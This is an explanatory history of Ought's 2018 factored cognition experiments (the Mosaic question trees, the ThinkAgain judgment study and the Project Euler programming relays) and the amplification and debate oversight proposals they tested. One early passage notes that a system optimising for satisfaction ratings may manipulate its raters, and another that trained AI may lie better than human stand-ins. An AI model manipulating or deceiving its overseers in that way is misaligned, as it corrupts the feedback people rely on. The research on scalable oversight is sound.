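# Ought's factored cognition experiments with human participants: results, funding and the move to Elicit

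## The idea to be tested and the founding of Ought (to early 2018)

Ought was a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco that looked for ways to use machine learning to help people think through hard questions. In 2018 and 2019 it ran experiments in which each participant worked on a small piece of a larger question and saw little or nothing of the rest. Ought called this *factored cognition*. The experiments mattered for AI safety because several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems assume that a person can break a hard intellectual task into parts simple enough for others to do, or to check, without knowing the whole. Ought later stopped these experiments and built Elicit, an AI research assistant.

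### Supervising work that nobody can check

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A short program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. Neither a program nor a person can provide the signal for tasks that the paper calls "beyond human scale". Its example is designing a public transit system. One person cannot weigh all the considerations, and waiting to see how a design turns out provides a new data point only after ten years.

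The usual workaround is to use a proxy such as user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and tends to correlate with what people want. But a system that optimises hard for satisfaction ratings may end up manipulating the users who give them, and this problem gets worse as the system gets better at optimising. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot check directly.

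### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, who in 2018 worked at the AI developer OpenAI, proposed to build the missing signal out of many small human judgments. The method, iterated amplification, needs a person, H, and a model, X, and it runs in a cycle:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help. A copy of X answers it. H asks a few more subquestions in the same way and then writes an answer to the original question.
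2. The researchers train X to produce that final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
3. H returns to work with copies of the improved X, and the cycle starts again.

Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the team made up of H and copies of X. At the start X answers at random, so H gets no help and X learns only what H can answer alone. H can then use X's simple answers to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. As this repeats, the team stays a little more capable than X. If all goes well, X eventually gives in one step roughly the answer that an exponentially large team of copies of H would have reached. X may reach it by a different route, since it learns only the team's answers.

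OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a summary for general readers, gives a more everyday example. Nobody can oversee every detail of a large computer network's security, but a person can split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways these might interact. Each part can be split again, down to questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

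In 2018 the evidence for the method came from five toy problems. One was to find where a given item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated k times. To find its place after 32 shuffles, H asks where it lands after 16, and then where an item starting from that place lands after 16 more. On all five problems, iterated amplification did nearly as well as ordinary training on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

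H, however, was a hand-written program, and the problems had known solutions and known ways of splitting them. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They thought humans probably can, and they did not require the split to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from.

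For the scheme to work, the training step must not introduce aims that H never had, and a team of well-behaved copies must also behave well as a team. Splitting must also keep adding ability with each round, without reaching a limit. Ought left the training step to others and sought evidence on how the team would behave and whether its ability would reach a limit.

### HCH, the unlimited tree

Christiano had already named the ideal case in January 2016, calling it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Asking the machine then amounts to asking a copy of Hugh, who can ask another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as the most precise definition available of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, but conceded that it has plenty of problems.

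If every copy of Hugh passes the question on unchanged, nobody does any work. Hugh has to answer what he can and pass down only questions that are in some sense smaller than the one he received. The definition alone doesn't guarantee a useful answer, because the result depends on how Hugh splits the question.

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's web page, uses a tree of limited depth, which is easier to picture, as a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer can look up facts and weigh considerations, but will make no progress on a question from an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose that person has 100 equally capable assistants, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately, and that each assistant has 100 more. Three layers of assistants come to 1,010,100 assistants and some 250,000 hours of thought, which is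 over a century of full-time work, although no one has spent more than fifteen minutes. The question is whether such a tree can do what one person could do in a century, or even in a week.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought hypothesized that people can solve hard problems by splitting them recursively into self-contained, interpretable subtasks that each take a person about ten minutes. The time limit varied, and in the thought experiment it is fifteen minutes. "Recursively" means that whoever receives a subtask may split it again. "Interpretable" means that a reader can follow each question and answer in ordinary language.

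Making each subtask self-contained is the hard part. The person who receives a subtask knows only what is on the screen. They don't see the original question or know what the others are doing, so whoever writes the subtask has to include everything the answer depends on.

- Would it cost a family of four less to drive from Paris to Rome than to take the train?
  - What do fuel and tolls cost for an ordinary family car driven from Paris to Rome?
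    - How many kilometres is it by road from Paris to Rome?
    - How many litres of petrol does an ordinary family car burn over 1,400 kilometres?
    - What does a litre of petrol cost in France and Italy at present?
    - What are the motorway tolls for a car driven from Paris to Rome?
  - What do train tickets from Paris to Rome cost for two adults and two children?

A stranger couldn't answer "How much are the tolls?", so the question has to name the vehicle and the route. Nobody can ask the question about petrol until someone has answered the one about distance, because it has to include that number. The people answering these simplest questions don't need to know about the family or the train.

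The tree is also missing a question about hotels, though the drive is long enough that the family may want to stay at one on the way. One person thinking about the trip for an afternoon would probably notice this. The person looking up tolls cannot raise the point because they do not know that anyone is travelling with children. Only the people near the top of the tree could have caught the omission, and they had ten minutes to work.

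Some kinds of thinking look much harder to split up than planning a travel budget. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, singled out problems that rely on concepts people normally learn over a long period, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. By then, a student has worked through the easier exercises and built up an intuition that is hard to put into words. A chain of strangers with fifteen minutes each would have to replace that intuition with something written down, and Stuhlmüller admitted not knowing quite how. Another hard case was the puzzle that people give up on at night and solve in the shower the next morning. Ought planned to choose its test problems from the cases most likely to refute the hypothesis.

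Factored cognition resembles crowdsourcing, where a company farms out small jobs to paid workers online, but differs in two ways. A company that crowdsources usually decides in advance how to divide the job, whereas Ought wanted the participants to divide it themselves at every level, including deciding which approach to try. Ought would also accept a division too expensive for any business, as long as it gave the right answer, because a trained model would one day replace whole branches of the tree. Training that model first required recording people as they thought in small, explicit steps, and Ought knew of no other concrete way to turn deliberation into training data.

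### Debate

A related proposal, debate, also shaped what Ought went on to test. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed showing two AI systems the same question and having each state an answer. The systems then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum and training rewards only winning, so the scheme depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

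Their example is a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge has seen only one of thousands of possible lines of argument, but if both sides are strong and chose their best moves, that line is evidence about the rest.

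Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, a count too long for the judge to do. Bob thinks the figure is false. Alice must then say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total was false, at least one of these figures must be false too. Bob points to it, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check is prime or not. A judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle problems in NP by checking answers directly, but with two perfect debaters the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is far larger.

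In practice, debaters are imperfect and judges are people, but the one experiment in the 2018 paper used a simple image classifier instead of a person to judge handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy was 88.9% when it saw six pixels that the debaters had picked, against 59.4% without a debate. The toy problems for amplification also had no human to do the splitting.

The two proposals differ in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no stake in the outcome answers them, whereas in debate, one of the two opponents answers them while defending a position.

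### People in place of models

By 2018 there were two schemes that depended on human abilities nobody had measured, and language models were too weak to take part in a test. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed that people play the AI systems as well as the human roles. Human–computer interaction researchers had long run similar "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. Irving and Askell wanted all-human debates and pointed to Ought as a group already doing the equivalent for amplification.

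In factored cognition experiments, a person takes the place of each copy of a model that the scheme calls for. Each part of the tree needs a different person, because someone who worked on two parts would carry knowledge from one to the other, and the parts would no longer be isolated.

If isolated people solved hard problems together in such a test, that would show that a workable way of splitting the problems exists and that people can find it. It would not show whether a model can learn to imitate them, or whether the splitting still works on problems too hard for any human team. Irving and Askell worried mostly about misleading positive results. In a debate experiment, the honest side might win only because the people assigned to lie were bad at it, and a trained AI system may be better at lying. They considered a negative result easier to believe, because they expected alignment to get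 harder as systems become more capable.

That last point is less secure for factored cognition. Christiano and colleagues list several ways in which copies of a model are easier to coordinate than a team of people. The copies can work one after another for as long as it takes, and nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics. A budget for human participants also runs out after perhaps a few hundred short tasks, while the theory involves trees with millions. So if people failed, the cause could be the idea, the instructions, or a tree that was too small. The hypothesis is that *some* way of splitting works, so one failed attempt cannot refute it. A long run of failures by capable people who were trying hard would still be a reason to doubt it.

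The practical case for using people as stand-ins for AI has since weakened. ESSEC Metalab, a research centre at a French business school, notes that any social scientist can now get sufficiently strong AI debaters, whereas in 2019 an experiment needed expensive human experts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has language models argue opposite sides for three rounds before a judge, which nobody could have done when Ought began.

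### The founding of Ought

According to *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, a first-person profile from the Foresight Institute, Stuhlmüller came to the subject from cognitive science, after a doctorate at MIT under Josh Tenenbaum and research at Stanford with Noah Goodman. *Ought — General Support (2018)*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's record of its first grant to Ought in May 2018, gives the new organisation's mission as to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Stuhlmüller believed that people would ultimately use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions, and he wanted a concrete picture of how, so that others could criticise and improve it. Ought planned to begin with conceptual work and prototypes and become more empirical later. It promised to put its results and code online and treated academic papers as optional.

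Christiano, whose proposal Ought was testing, was close to the project from the start. He donated his own money to Ought and sat on its board, where he remained when Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which listed his enthusiasm among its reasons for the grant. This overlap is not surprising in such a small field, and few others understood the proposal well enough to judge the work. But the early confidence in Ought came from fewer independent people than the list of supporters suggests.

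Ought spent its first months mostly on groundwork. In March 2018 it published a technical review in which it classified the possible ways of splitting up cognitive work and chose one to build. It also ran an online study with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which participants judged how likely statements about politics and numerical estimates were to be true, with more time at each attempt. They wanted to train a model to predict people's slow, careful judgments from their quick ones. The data were poorly suited to this, and Ought reported in July 2018 that the project had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for relatively little scientific gain.

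By then, Ought had done no serious experiments on factored cognition itself, only informal trials in which one user filled in a whole tree alone. These trials didn't test the hard part, which is having participants work in isolation from one another. The staff thought they should already have tried it with several people and planned to do so within two months, with about five participants.

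## Answering reading questions through trees of small tasks (2018)

To test people in isolation, Ought needed software that would show each participant one question and hide everything else, so it built a web app called Mosaic. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber wrote the first version, which Ought released by July 2018. It could display a tree of questions and answers but could not divide the work among several people. The staff planned to have a human manager assign the tasks, but this was harder for the manager than they had expected. The group sessions began only after a contractor, Zak Miller, automated the job.

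### How Mosaic worked

A participant in Mosaic saw one *workspace* at a time, a screen with a single question, room for notes, and any subquestions asked so far and their answers. The participant could add notes, ask another subquestion or answer the question. Each subquestion opened a new workspace for someone else.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, part of its March 2018 technical review, explains the process with a multiplication problem. Someone asked "What is 351 × 5019?" can ask one person for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, and add the two answers. If the clock stops while the first person waits for those answers, that person gets extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of a time limit. Ought preferred to let the first person leave and have someone else continue from the workspace once the answers arrived. Anything the first person had worked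 out but not written down was then lost.

Some questions are about a text that is too long to include, such as a book. For these, Ought used *pointers*, which are links to hidden text. In Mosaic, a participant created a pointer by putting square brackets around a piece of text, and other workspaces could then refer to it. Whoever received a pointer could open it or pass it on unopened. If the two numbers in the multiplication are behind pointers, the next person can set out a general method for multiplying without opening either one.

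An automatic scheduler assigned work to participants. It kept them from sharing a workspace, spread the work evenly over the main questions, and made sure they dealt with subquestions before the question that depended on them.

Mosaic had two ways of keeping each contribution small. With a *time budget*, every workspace started with a fixed amount of time. Working there used up that time, and anyone who asked a subquestion could give it part of what remained. A participant with ten minutes who gave three minutes to each of three subquestions had one minute left. The time given to the main question therefore limited the whole tree, and participants had to judge how much time each subquestion was worth. With a *character limit*, Mosaic capped the amount of text that could enter and leave a workspace.

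Ought also made some participants *oracles*, who had full background information and no time limit. Oracles answered the subquestions that other people could obviously have split up and solved, so that ordinary participants could spend their time on the parts where nobody knew whether splitting would work.

### One question and its tree

Most of the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, in which candidates read a passage and choose among several answers. The tree below is invented, but the question at the top is based on one from an SAT practice test. The passage comes from George Eliot's novel *Silas Marner*, in which a miserly weaver loses his gold and then adopts a small girl, Eppie. Words in italics stand for pointers.

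- Which of *the four options* best describes how the narrator of *the passage* represents Silas's character before he adopted Eppie?
  - Which sentences of *the passage* tell us about Silas before he adopted Eppie?
    - Which sentences in *the first half* tell us about Silas before he adopted Eppie?
    - Which sentences in *the second half* tell us about Silas before he adopted Eppie?
  - Do *these sentences* present Silas's gold as requiring him to behave in certain ways?
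  - Do *these sentences* present Silas's gold as seeming to multiply on its own?
  - Do *these sentences* contrast how Silas treats his neighbours now with how he treated them before?
  - Do *these sentences* imply that Silas cannot remember his life before Eppie?

The people at the bottom of the tree have to find the relevant sentences before anyone can check the four options against them. They have only 90 seconds each, and reading half of a 600-word passage takes over a minute. A participant then receives those sentences with the question about the gold. Eliot writes that the gold "had asked that he should sit weaving longer and longer", so the participant answers yes, and the first option is correct.

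A little later in the novel, Eliot also writes that Silas's "mind was growing into memory". The participant with the question about memory may take this to mean that he had no memory before, and answer yes as well. The person at the top now has two options that both seem right. The word "best" in the question means the options must be compared, but each of the two people who looked at the text saw only one of them. The person at the top can ask another subquestion that compares the two, or guess.

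Even this small tree has eight workspaces, so at 90 seconds each it takes 12 minutes of work if nobody makes a mistake. Mistakes are serious because people higher up rely on answers they have no time to check. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, an early design for such a system, therefore favoured letting participants go back and improve earlier work, so that less would depend on each person getting it right the first time.

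### The seven sessions

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants, who came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety) and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 participant-hours in total, including time spent discussing strategy and giving feedback. Participants worked on SAT reading questions in six of the sessions. Every session except the last had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

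In the second session, the participants worked on five questions. If eight people each filled a workspace every 90 seconds for a full hour, they would complete 320 workspaces, or 64 per question. The real number must have been lower, because the participants also used the hour to talk.

Mosaic had at most ten participants, so in any tree with more than ten workspaces, somebody had to work on more than one, and those workspaces were not isolated from each other. Participants also had a shared chat for discussing strategy and problems, where a careless remark could have revealed part of a passage. Repeat work and leaks in the chat would both have made the questions easier than they should have been.

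The participants were also unusual in that they already knew the theory behind the experiment, which was deliberate. Stuhlmüller explained in an online reply that it is easy in this field to do "busywork" that doesn't help answer the real question. At this stage he wanted good criticism of the set-up more than data. The set-up changed a lot from week to week, and he thought it would have been a mistake to stop and run any one version on a larger scale. But the changes make it hard to combine the results of the seven sessions, and people who work on AI safety for a living may do better at such a task than the paid strangers that a larger experiment would need.

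### Slow answers and frantic work

The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted, which Ought attributed to lack of time. A reading question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when the participants split it up, or 6 to 24 times as long. Ought did not specify whether it meant hours on the clock or hours of work, but the two are close in a session like the second. Seven to ten people working on five questions for an hour can give each question 1.4 to 2 hours of work.

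A slowdown of this size is a serious obstacle to testing the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence against it, because the hypothesis allows for very wasteful ways of splitting a problem. At the same rate, a problem that takes one person 40 hours would need 240 to 960 participant-hours, many times what Ought used in all seven sessions combined. A harder problem may also need a deeper tree, with more handovers and so more overhead.

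The time limits forced participants to split up the work, but they also made people rush, and Ought suspected that this "frantic action" made the problem harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about character limits, such as a maximum of 400 characters in and out of each workspace. A character limit restricts what participants know but leaves them time to think, which fits the hypothesis that people don't need to know the whole problem.

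A limit of 400 characters is still severe, because a 600-word passage has about 3,500 characters and takes nine workspaces to read once. Without a time limit, a participant could spend an hour on 400 characters, whereas the hypothesis describes ten-minute tasks.

Ought used oracles to deal with the lack of time, because one quick reply from an oracle can replace a whole branch of the tree. But a tree with oracles only shows that the remaining branches work. Someone has to decide which subquestions are routine, and if they get this wrong, the oracle may be doing the step that people with limited context could not have done.

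Participants also needed shared habits. For example, someone with time left in the budget could keep working or return the time for others to use. *Networks of Workspaces* had left open how budgets should work. Participants collected proposed rules in a shared document, but did not yet agree on them or follow them consistently. Ought concluded that it needed a mostly stable team whose members could get better at splitting questions and try out strategies together.

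In its earliest internal trials, Ought asked people to hold back, for instance by leaving some of their time unused or not opening too many pointers. It later dropped these requests and let participants do anything Mosaic permitted. This was simpler for participants, and the limits no longer depended on their cooperation.

### Reusing earlier answers

Alongside Mosaic, Ought worked on programs that could reduce human labour by reusing people's earlier actions. One was *Patchwork*, a text-only program by Ben Weinstein-Raun that records every screen a person sees and what they do there. If exactly the same screen comes up again, Patchwork repeats the action without human input. This assumes that a person would always respond to the same screen in the same way.

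Pointers make such repeats more common. The question "Is this list sorted?" looks the same for every list while the list is hidden, so one person's first step can be reused for all of them. Time budgets make repeats less common, because a screen that shows 80 seconds left doesn't match one that shows 90. Patchwork did not have budgets yet, but Ought considered rounding them heavily or hiding them behind pointers.

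Patchwork also led the staff to think that they should perhaps have worked out the concepts in a program like it before building Mosaic. They now expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic.

Later in 2018, Ought replaced Patchwork with Affable, by Derek Elkins, which can export the actions it has learned as a readable program. Elkins tested it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. He answered the question "What does this expression evaluate to?" for two short expressions by splitting it into small steps. Affable could then evaluate any other expression without human help.

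This saved a lot of work, but evaluating an expression means applying a few fixed rules over and over. People can't easily write out such rules for reading a novel, and two workspaces about different passages will rarely look the same. Mosaic did not have this kind of automation, so people did every step themselves in the seven sessions.

### Ought's verdict

Ought hesitated to draw conclusions about factored cognition from the sessions. If pressed, it would say that factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, though they had finished only a few so far.

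Ought called the sessions exploratory. They were meant to build intuition and to improve the app, the strategies and the choice of questions. Ought did not expect them to provide substantial evidence for or against the hypothesis, and thought this would probably remain true for at least another few months. It also suspected that the sessions had not reached "the hard core of factored cognition". The participants could rely on their ordinary ability to read English, and they had practised on this one kind of problem. For training data, Ought eventually wanted much finer steps, closer to algorithms for reasoning with concepts.

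The SAT questions also had a weakness as test material. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, a 1990 study, found that college students scored well above chance on such questions without seeing the passage, and that those who did well tended to have high verbal SAT scores. The SAT has changed since then, but if this still holds, a capable person at the top of a tree could sometimes pick the right option from its wording alone, regardless of what the people below had found. Checking for this would require comparing the trees with people who see only the question and the options, and Ought reported no such comparison.

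The sessions used about half of the roughly 100 participant-hours that Ought spent on experiments in the second half of 2018. The rest went to a relay game in which participants worked on a problem one after another. Early in 2019, Ought moved from splitting up questions to splitting up the evaluation of answers.

### ThinkAgain, an earlier and larger study

In July 2018, Ought finished an online study with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that had collected far more data from far more people. It concerned the other half of iterated amplification, training the model. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that it makes sense to rely mostly on quick judgments because a large training set would cost far too much if each judgment took five hours of research.

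*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes two tasks that participants did on the study's website, ThinkAgain. In one, they estimated without looking anything up how likely it was that, for example, a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a first probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60 seconds, and then had another 180 seconds for a final answer. In the other task, they judged statements by American politicians and journalists. They could search online, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

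The team had first tried paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but could not find a payment scheme that rewarded honest effort without also tempting them to look up the answers. It then recruited volunteers on social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. More than 800 people provided about 25,000 judgments.

Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the team had hoped, so there was little for a model to learn about what extra thinking adds. Most people answered only a few questions, and Evans and colleagues could not rule out that the better two-thirds were all equally skilled. On the estimation task, a program that always predicted 50% had a mean squared error of 0.138, and the best method reduced this to 0.098. On the political statements, the error fell only from 0.137 to 0.123. The best method used other people's answers to the same question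 and ignored its wording, so it could not have helped with a question that nobody had answered yet.

Two members of the team tried to predict the slow judgments by hand and did about as well as the simple models. Ought took this as some evidence that the algorithms had not missed an obvious pattern in the data. Stuhlmüller's 400 hours of work had produced relatively little, so for its next academic collaboration Ought planned to explain the purpose to new members in more depth and to decide every month whether to continue, change course or stop. It put the prediction problem aside until it could use data from factored cognition itself.

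## Programming in ten-minute relays (2018)

Ought spent the other half of its experiment time in late 2018 on a looser way of sharing a problem. Volunteers worked one after another on programming puzzles, for ten minutes each, and nobody told them how to divide the work. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, had suggested the game in 2017 after reading Christiano's blog. Ben Goldhaber, a contractor, built the software and ran the experiment for Ought from September to November 2018.

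### From an email chain to a web app

In Shlegeris's version, the first player receives a programming puzzle by email and has ten minutes to write the email the second player will receive. New players continue the chain until someone solves the puzzle. His example asked about cube numbers whose digits can be rearranged to form other cubes. He expected to make little progress on it in ten minutes, but was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours.

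The players would keep a list of tasks at the top of the email. A first player who thinks of three approaches might add three tasks, each to investigate and summarize one approach, and then a fourth to read the summaries and pursue the best approach. The next player would then take the first task on the list.

Shlegeris guessed that building the visible part of a web app might take less than twice as long in a relay, because it is often a series of small steps in an obvious order. Translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools seemed impossible to Shlegeris in ten-minute turns, however many people took part. Shlegeris also wanted to know how the slowdown depends on the length of a turn, since ten-second turns would surely be hopeless and two-week turns fairly comfortable.

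Goldhaber replaced the email with a shared Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The app enforced the ten-minute limit and had a page where players could pick a puzzle. All the puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take some insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber's team thought each puzzle in the experiment would take a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

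The first player saw only the puzzle, and each later player also saw the notes and code that earlier players had left. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website checks automatically. Unlike Mosaic, the relay did not require a tree of subquestions, because Ought wanted to see how people would choose to divide the work.

### Four puzzles solved out of forty

103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The chain grew to more than five people on 25 of the puzzles. Ought had published slightly different interim figures in December 2018: 98 users, 281 attempts and 47 hours, with at least five attempts on 25 puzzles.

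Each puzzle took an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, but players spread their 281 turns very unevenly. One puzzle took 41 turns, about a seventh of the total.

| Puzzle | Turns | Maximum time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with steady progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Unsolved, with an answer off by 0.00000001 |
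| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with a bug in the code |

On the four solved puzzles, the relay took about 1.1 to 2.3 times as long as the estimate for one person working alone. This is much lower than the 6 to 24 times that Ought reported for reading questions in Mosaic. But it leaves out the 36 puzzles that nobody finished, where the relay was probably slowest, so it probably understates how much splitting up the work slowed it down.

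If one person could solve a puzzle in an hour, a chain of average length, with seven turns, could finish it only if the relay took less than 1.2 times as long. If the relay took ten times as long, the puzzle would need 60 turns, and no chain got that far. A tenfold slowdown could therefore have been typical without showing up in the solved puzzles.

A rough correction is to divide the total time spent by the number of successes, which gives 12 hours per solved puzzle, or 8 to 36 times the 20 to 90 minutes for one person. This assumes that every chain has the same chance of finishing on each turn. That is certainly wrong, because the first player or two will usually still be working out what the puzzle means. Even if the assumption held, there were only four successes, so the data would fit anything from about 5 to 44 hours per puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that a slowdown of 1.1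 to 2.3 times is too optimistic, but not how large the slowdown was.

### Prize Strings

In the puzzle Prize Strings, a school gives a prize to each child who is never absent three days in a row and is late at most once. A string of letters records each child's attendance, with O for on time, A for absent and L for late. The task is to count the 30-letter strings that win the prize.

There are about 206 trillion possible strings, too many to go through one by one. Brumme, in *Problem 191*, part of a large collection of worked solutions, gets around this by keeping track of only three numbers: the days left, the current run of absences and the number of times the child has been late. Everything else about the past is irrelevant. For a four-day period, the count works like this:

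- If the child is on time on the first day, 19 of the ways to fill the other three days win the prize.
- If the child is absent on the first day, 17 do.
- If the child is late on the first day, 7 do, because the child can't be late again.

The total is 43. The program finds 19, 17 and 7 the same way, by looking one day further ahead, and saves each result so it never computes it twice. For 30 days it needs at most 180 results.

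The relay players solved this puzzle in three turns, each building quickly on the one before. The puzzle suits a relay unusually well because once someone has seen which three numbers matter, they can explain the method in a few lines, and the next player can write the program without redoing the thinking. The puzzle also includes the answer for four days, 43, so anyone who takes over the code can check it in seconds.

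### Pandigital Step Numbers

The Project Euler problem *Step Numbers* is to count the pandigital step numbers below $10^{40}$. In a step number, such as 45656, each digit differs from the next by one. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9.

The method is similar. In *Problem 178*, Brumme tracks the current digit, how many digits are still to come and which digits have already appeared. The digits that have appeared are stored as a *bitmask*, ten yes-or-no marks, one for each digit. If all ten marks are "yes" at the end, the number is pandigital. Brumme gives Project Euler's difficulty ratings as 55% for this puzzle and 45% for Prize Strings, so this puzzle should have been only somewhat harder.

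The relay players made a lot of progress on the task, but one line of their code mistakenly marked the first digit of each number as not yet seen. The error was still there when the 41st player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure. Each player had ten minutes to understand a fairly large program written by strangers, and had no particular reason to suspect that line.

The mistake would also have been hard to notice from the output. A pandigital step number that starts with any digit from 1 to 8 has to reach both 0 and 9, and it passes its first digit again on the way from one to the other. The program would mark the digit as seen then. It would only miss numbers that start with 9 and never return to it, so the total would be too low but still look reasonable.

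A player could have caught the bug quickly by running the program on numbers of up to ten digits. The only pandigital step number in that range is 9876543210, and a program with this bug but no others would have counted none. But unlike Prize Strings, this puzzle doesn't give the answer for a smaller case, so a player would have had to think of the test and spend part of a turn on it. One person working alone for an hour easily has time for that. In a relay, each player had to choose between checking other people's work and adding to it, and a check mostly benefited whoever came next.

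### Notes for the next player

Even without bugs, a relay loses time whenever someone new has to catch up. Suppose that each turn lasts $L$ minutes, that a player needs $r$ of them to understand the state of the work, and that the player then works as fast as one person would. The relay takes

$$\frac{L}{L-r}$$

times as long as one person. With ten-minute turns, five minutes of catching up doubles the time and nine minutes makes it ten times as long. If catching up takes the full ten minutes, nobody ever gets anything done. With 30-minute turns, nine minutes of catching up would add only about 40%. This is a simplification, but it answers part of Shlegeris's question: when a turn is barely longer than the time it takes to catch up, small differences in the quality of the notes matter a great deal.

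One player in the experiment recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when the notes named a specific task. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

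Players gradually found ways to make the notes easier to use. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out old material so that others could tell what to skip. On a puzzle about triples of primes, some players used their turns to clean up the document and write out the next steps. Ought listed three habits that seemed to help:

- spending part of the turn preparing the next one, for instance by restating the problem more simply
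- writing tests for the parts of the solution
- keeping a list of tasks that showed which were ready to do and which were still too vague

Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial yet about which strategies work best. Goldhaber later concluded that software for such systems should let players hide whatever the next person doesn't need, and that players should decide what a piece of work must produce before they start it. Both changes would make a relay more like the trees in Mosaic.

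Good notes may not be enough if the work behind them is bad. Software developers now have a similar problem when they switch AI coding agents from one model to another in the middle of a task. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheaper model start on real software problems and a stronger one take over partway through. With two Claude models, the stronger one solved 79.2% of the problems when it worked alone, 69.2% when it inherited the cheaper model's edited files and the full record of its work, and 72.4% when it inherited only the files. With two GPT models, the figures were 83.7%, 67.5% and 79.7%.

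The record helped when the weaker Claude model took over from the stronger one. The weaker model solved 65.6% with the record, 60.9% without it and 54.6% when it worked alone. So a record helps if a more capable worker wrote it and can hurt if a less capable one did. The relay players differed widely in skill, and some might have done better to ignore the notes and start again.

Ganz and colleagues also tested that option and found that, for the Claude models, discarding the cheaper model's work and starting over cost less and was more successful than continuing with the full record, even counting the cost of the discarded work. Goldhaber's experiment made no such comparison. However, the agents' work changed hands only once and had no ten-minute limit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a chain of people. *Handoff Debt* (2026) also sets up a comparison between free-form summaries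 and fixed-format notes, which would have been useful for the relay too.

### Limits of the experiment

The relay had no control group of similar people solving the same puzzles alone, so the solo times are estimates. If the estimates are twice the true times, the ratios for the solved puzzles become 2.2 to 4.6.

Some players could not have solved these puzzles alone even with unlimited time, so when a chain failed, it was hard to tell whether the relay format or the players' ability was the cause. Several times, a weaker player also set the others back by adding a bug.

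Most players were also new to the game. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave things in better order, rather than try to get as far as possible. The 103 players shared 48 hours of work, an average of fewer than three turns each, and most had even fewer because a small group did much of the work.

Forty puzzles were also too many for the time available. If the players had spent the same 48 hours on ten puzzles, each puzzle would have had almost five hours. They might have solved more of those ten, and the failures would have been more informative.

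A more basic problem is that factored cognition requires each piece of work to be isolated, and a relay does not do this. Players could read the puzzle and everything that others had written, and lacked only the time to take it in. A strong player could ignore the notes and solve an easy puzzle alone in one turn, and this would count as a success for the relay. But a relay could also fail because everyone had to read a long document, which a tree of separate questions is meant to avoid. Either result would therefore have been weak evidence about the trees that iterated amplification needs.

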